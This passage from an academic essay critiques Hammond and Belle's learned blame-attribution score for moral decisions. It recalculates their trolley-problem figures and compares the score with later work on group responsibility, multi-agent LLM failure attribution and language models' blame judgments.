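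In the teamwork experiment, the difference between 0.002 and 0 is too small to mean much. Unless the strategies differed greatly in cost, a score of 0.002 means that failing to spread tasks uniformly made a player about 0.2 percentage points less likely to get the top rating. With 7,446 records, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about one percentage point. The model also adjusts only for the game level. Good players may choose better strategies and carry them out better, in which case the program's estimate of the strategy's effect would include some of the effect of skill, the same problem as with Alfred's unrecorded bus.

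### Recalculating the trolley scores

The trolley scores are easier to check, because Hammond and Belle chose the success probabilities themselves. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, use those probabilities and the blame formula.

The score of 0.307 for flipping the switch is plausible. The switch has a 0.4 probability of failing, which would kill the five people, while jumping in front of the trolley would certainly save them. δ is therefore 0.4, and accounting for the loss of the agent's life reduces it to 0.307. Pushing the person on the side track would leave the five with a 0.2 chance of dying, so comparing the switch with that action could give a score of at most 0.2. The agent is therefore to blame for the five deaths mainly because they did not sacrifice their own life.

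The blame scores for the family's deaths are too high. If the family is on the side track with probability 0.3 and the switch works with probability 0.6, flipping it kills them with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Cost can only reduce blame, so the score cannot exceed 0.18, but Hammond and Belle report 0.264. If the family is there with probability 0.6, the limit is 0.36, but the reported score is 0.554. To produce these scores, the switch would have to work at least 88% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

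Hammond and Belle do not discuss this discrepancy. It may come from the small number of records. Only about 12 answers cover the context with 100 people on the main track and the family on the side track, and perhaps few of those participants chose the switch. If three did, there would be about a one in five chance that the switch worked in all three records, and the program might then learn that the switch almost always works. The scores roughly double when the probability doubles, as Hammond and Belle expected, but this follows from the formula even if the program has learned the wrong success rate.

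The scores for letting the 100 people die look too low. They die for certain if the agent does nothing and survive for certain if the agent jumps, so δ is 1. With *N* = 1, the blame relative to jumping is

1 − (utility of the agent's life − utility of the 100 lives)

Overall blame is the largest score over all the alternatives, so this number cannot exceed the reported 0.153 or 0.110. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the agent's life must therefore be worth more than the 100 lives combined, by at least 0.847 in one case and 0.890 in the other. Hammond and Belle gave each life the same utility in every context, and jumping saves whoever is on the side track, so the gap must be the same in both cases and would have to be at least 0.890.

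Such a large gap conflicts with another number in the paper. Hammond and Belle set *N* to 0.762 in the five-person example because this was 1.1 times the highest expected utility of any action. That highest utility must therefore have been about 0.693. An agent who does nothing survives, so the agent's life alone cannot be worth more than 0.693. If the same utility function applies to both examples, blame for letting the 100 people die should be at least about 0.307 (1 − 0.693), twice the higher of the two reported scores.

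A shortage of records would not explain this second discrepancy, because the constraints fix who lives and dies when the agent does nothing or jumps. Hammond and Belle do not mention the discrepancy, and the published numbers are not enough to identify its cause.

### Nobody was asked about blame

None of the three datasets contains judgments of blame. Participants in the trolley survey were asked what they would do, not how much they would blame someone else for doing it. Hammond and Belle describe their experiments as comparing the system with "human judgement", but they could check its scores only against their own expectations. They call the scores "prima facie, in line with human intuitions".

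What people would do is a poor guide to whom they would blame. Someone may admit that they would never jump in front of a trolley to save strangers, but still blame a person who lets 100 people die. Someone else may be unwilling to push anyone but think no worse of those who would. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner supported their definition of blame with commonsense intuitions about puzzling cases from the literature, so it does not supply the missing evidence of whom people blame.

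Later studies have collected the kind of data a proper test would need. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presented participants with a bank account hack to which a human user and an AI system had both contributed. Participants judged how far each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution, which is close to what δ measures. Researchers could use answers like these to calculate a blame score from each participant's own probabilities and compare it with the blame that participant assigned.

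*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests a different model in this way. In that model, blame depends on causation, intent, and whether someone had a duty and the ability to prevent the harm. Mock jurors answered yes or no to each of these points and also divided fault between the parties. The researchers concluded that a juror's answers reliably predicted how that juror ranked the parties by fault. For comparison, they paired jurors' divisions of fault with other jurors' answers 1,000 times. Hammond and Belle could have run a simple version of this test by asking their trolley participants how much they would blame someone for each of the four actions.

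## What the score offers machine ethics and accountable AI agents

### Rules, choices and a mix of both

Some researchers who want machines to make moral judgments write the principles down themselves. The designers of HERA (2017) programmed several moral theories into the system as rules, using the same kind of causal model as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An expert has to build each model and choose its utilities by hand. GenEth (2014) needs less manual work because it searches for general principles that fit ethicists' verdicts on particular dilemmas. Someone still has to pick out the ethically relevant features of each case, and Hammond and Belle object that GenEth only ranks options and assumes that the result of every action is certain.

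Other researchers start from ordinary people's choices. The Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Kim and colleagues (2018) built a model that infers abstract moral principles and tested its predictions against those answers. Noothigattu and colleagues (2017) developed a way to combine all participants' preferences into a single decision.

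Hammond and Belle combine logical rules with probabilities and utilities learned from choices. They believe theirs is the first working system to do this, though none of the rules they tried is a moral one. Their program learns from records of what people did or said they would do, whereas GenEth learns from ethicists' judgments about what someone ought to do.

### Before acting and after harm

An AI agent could use a blame score to choose its next action, and people could use one to judge an action after it has done harm. The definition suits the first use better because it relies only on probabilities from before the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expected autonomous agents to use it mainly for choosing actions.

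The score ignores what an action caused, which people usually want to know after harm. Two doctors who rely on a CT scan get the same score for wrong treatment, even if only one of them gives the wrong treatment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by what the agent believed and intended, but also consider what the act caused when they decide on punishment.

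Several of the uses Hammond and Belle propose involve judging decisions after they are made. A hospital could use a model of expert behaviour to quantify how culpable a doctor is for a death due to medical error. A team in training could use one to review its decisions. Hammond and Belle also suggest comparing the trolley model with models of individuals or other populations, and mention "ethics bots", personal models of someone's moral preferences that could carry over from one domain to another. They warn that "unchecked automation" of moral decisions could lead to unethical consequences, and present their system as one possible step towards machines that act in line with human values. They pursue this work despite the risk because autonomous systems already make decisions with moral consequences.

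A score for an AI system's action also doesn't determine which person or company should be held responsible for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot assign some to the AI. This is relevant to the worry that people will blame the nearest human operator for a machine's failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone".

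An agent that always chose the action with the lowest blame score could make extreme sacrifices for small benefits. The action that makes an outcome least likely has a δ of 0 against every alternative, so its blame for that outcome is 0 whatever its cost. In Hammond and Belle's trolley problems, only jumping in front of the trolley saves everyone on the tracks, and their condition on *N* means that cost can reduce the blame for a death but never remove it. An agent that minimised blame for deaths on the tracks would therefore always jump, even to save a pet. Because the formula uses cost only to reduce the blame for harmful actions, an agent would have to weigh blame against its other goals to avoid needlessly costly ones.

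*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) describes a way to steer an agent away from blameworthy actions. It modifies Q-learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how good each action is, by changing those rewards. The method gets its causal information from a definition of what actually caused an outcome, so it does not depend on a learned score like Hammond and Belle's.

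### Two assassins

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. If each thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the other will shoot, holding fire would lower the probability of death from 1 to 0.9, so δ is 0.1. If each is certain that the other will shoot, δ is 0 and neither is to blame under the score. Beckers makes the same argument about a firing squad of ten and calls the result unacceptable.

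Beckers's alternative keeps Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison of probabilities and adds to it. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and, as far as the agent believed, at least one of these was true of some alternative:

- it would have made the outcome less likely;
- it would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent's own action caused it.

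The assassins meet the second condition because an assassin who held fire would not have caused the death, even though the victim would still have died.

Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first because agents can sometimes make themselves less likely to cause a harm by making the harm itself more likely. In one example, a bomb has two switches. If the second assassin leaves his switch off, the bomb explodes with probability 0.6, and if he turns it on, it explodes for certain. Because of the wiring, turning the switch on lowers the probability that his own choice causes the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. Beckers still holds him responsible for turning it on.

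A version with degrees adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times the increase in the probability of causing it. For assassins who are certain of each other, the first term is 0 and the second is α, so their responsibility equals whatever α the user picks. This fixes the zero but adds another subjective number, much like *N*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly answer this by treating causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. Under their definition of causation, each shot is part of the cause of death. They also defend the score of zero, using the example of a voter whose candidate the army would install anyway. They think it reasonable that the voter has no blame for the result if the army is certain to succeed, but they doubt that anyone could be that certain.

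Separating the ingredients does not fully answer Beckers, because his version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account already treats causation as a separate condition. An agent must be both a cause and blameworthy to be responsible, so with a blame score of 0, neither assassin is responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never say how to combine the ingredients, and a rule that let causation and intention establish responsibility without blameworthiness would avoid the problem. Hammond and Belle's program could not apply such a rule as it stands, because it computes only blameworthiness and its PSDD discards the equations that would show whose bullet killed the victim.

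### What the agent was trying to do

The score also does not account for intention. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. If the bomb is sure to kill both, Louis gets the same blame for each death, since δ is the same for both deaths and the cost discount does not depend on the outcome.

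Under their definition, an agent intends to affect an outcome if, roughly, the agent would have had no reason to act if the action could not change that outcome. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus, but would have planted it even if it made no difference to Sibella, so he intended only Rufus's death.

Hammond and Belle leave intention to future work and call it a natural extension, but it may be harder than that suggests. The definition of intention requires holding an outcome fixed while changing the action, and their back-door formula covers only interventions on decisions. If utilities add up and no outcome influences another, the calculation is easy, because one can take the utility of the fixed outcome from the original action and everything else from the alternative. In the plain trolley problem, if the five people were safe either way, doing nothing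 would be the better choice, so an agent who pulls the lever does so in order to save them. If outcomes affect each other, the program would need causal information that it does not have.

### Blame in groups

Suppose that fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch. They all overfish, and the stocks collapse. Each could justifiably say that the others were going to overfish anyway, which makes his own δ close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it "somewhat disconcerting" that everyone's blame could be far below an equal share. If the fishermen are treated as a single agent, their blameworthiness is close to 1, because together they could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left open how to divide this group blame among individuals.

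*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, the 2019 follow-up, divides a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a total. Each member's share is the average difference that member makes by joining the group, taken over all the orders in which members could join one at a time. Mu and Najib (2026) use the same method in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* for agents whose actions have uncertain results.

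In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib ask how likely a crash would have been if some of the cars had kept to their actual behaviour and the rest had done their best to avoid it:

| Cars that keep to their behaviour | Probability of a crash |
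|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's responsibility is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is 0.24. The first car gets more because it had a better chance of stopping. The two add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

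The next table shows that the two methods give different results on the earlier examples. δ is calculated on the assumption that each agent is certain what the others will do, and it ignores cost. Mu and Najib do not discuss the assassins or the fishermen, but the shares follow from their formula.

| Case | δ | Mu and Najib's share |
|---|---|---|
| Two assassins | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| Two cars | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.64 and 0.24 |
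| Fifty fishermen | 0 each | 0.02 each |

The individual blame scores can add up to more than 1 or to 0, while the Shapley shares always add up to the avoidable risk. However, Mu and Najib's measure ignores what each agent believed, so a fisherman who had good reason to think his own restraint pointless gets the same share as one who thought it would save the fish stocks. Mu and Najib do not claim to formalise moral responsibility, and they supply the probabilities by hand. They also compute equilibria in which each agent weighs its responsibility against its expected reward, which would avoid the problem of an agent that only minimises blame.

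Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, study responsibility gaps, which are cases where agents break a rule but no single agent is responsible. In their example, either of two factories can kill the fish in a river by dumping a pollutant. Neither factory alone can guarantee that the fish survive, so under their all-or-nothing test nobody is responsible, even if only one pollutes. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score, that factory would be blamed, provided it thought the other might not pollute. Jiang and Naumov examine how to decide whether a gap closes if one also asks who is responsible for nobody being responsible.

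### Whose beliefs and values

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the user judge an agent by the beliefs it ought to have had. Hammond and Belle's program instead takes its probabilities from the records of a population. This sometimes helps, because if enough patients with heart conditions have died after taking a drug, the model will reflect the danger even if a lazy doctor never read the warning. But the program would also assign blame to a doctor who prescribed the drug before anyone had discovered the danger.

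The records can also make an agent seem less blameworthy than it is. If they don't show which drivers had been drinking, the model gives a drunk driver the accident risk of an average driver. The method in the 2018 preprint lets the user replace the probabilities of different circumstances, but this would not help here because drinking is not one of the model's variables.

Another problem with learning values from choices is that harmful actions receive less blame the more common they are. Suppose 80% of drivers speed. The program assumes that choices are proportional to expected utility, so it might assign speeding a utility of 0.8 and keeping to the limit 0.2. Keeping to the limit then has 0.6 less utility than speeding, and with *N* = 1, a speeding driver's blame for an accident is only 0.4 times δ. If half of drivers sped, it would be the full δ. A personal ethics bot that learned this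 way would be even more lenient, because it would treat its owner's bad habits as evidence of what is worth doing.

Hammond and Belle suggest that logical queries might help find biases in the data and that constraints might help limit them, though they call this a highly non-trivial problem. A user can also supply a utility function instead of having the model learn values from choices, but then has to decide whose values to include.

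### Later work on AI agents

Later papers on machine ethics, including *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023), cite Hammond and Belle's work. In the same year, Belle used the program as an example in a broader argument for combining formal theories of belief, intention and causation with models that learn from data. Belle acknowledged that the program does not work out how actions produce their effects or account for the roles of several actors, and described this line of research as a small step towards accountable automation.

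As developers began to build systems in which several language models work together, they needed to know which model had caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems and marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in each. They tested three automated methods for identifying both. The best found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. These methods detect errors but don't account for what an agent believed or the drawbacks of its alternatives.

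*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails, and assigns the failure to the agent that acted at that step. Like δ, this test is counterfactual, but it has no degrees. Suppose one agent's mistake raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.99, and another's then raises it to 1. The benchmark assigns the failure entirely to the second agent. δ would be 0.89 for the first and 0.01 for the second, which is more useful to someone deciding what to fix.

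With AI agents, developers can also often avoid one of Hammond and Belle's main difficulties, which is having to assume that the records contain every common cause. They can restart a software agent from a saved point, make it act differently, and see how often the task still fails, which estimates the effect of do(*a*) directly. These reruns would not supply the utilities or settle what the agent should have known.

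Instead of using the formula, one could ask a language model who is to blame. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Two psychology experts had rated each person in a set of stories on a four-level scale from "no" to "high", and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed. The models' answers only partly matched the experts', and larger models tended to agree with the experts more.

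One of the stories shows what the blame score would leave out. A general orders a strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The general's δ is low if he had no reason to expect anyone inside. If either of the others could have prevented the injuries, δ is 1 for both, and their scores can differ only through the cost of disobeying an order. Yu, Kong and colleagues also consider whether each person acted freely, intended the action and had a duty to prevent the harm, none of which the formula represents separately.

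In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), language models and people largely agreed on how responsible patients are for harmful behaviour such as smoking, but models without a reasoning step held patients less responsible than people did for the resulting disease and for being denied treatment. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that making the other party in a dispute female multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict against the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2 in four models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), verdicts that spread blame among several people flipped 2.7 times more often than other verdicts when researchers altered the story.

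None of these studies uses a score like Hammond and Belle's, but their findings suggest an advantage of one. The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone can check whether a person's sex is among them. But someone still has to turn a story into variables, probabilities and costs, and if a language model does this, its biases can enter the score through those inputs.
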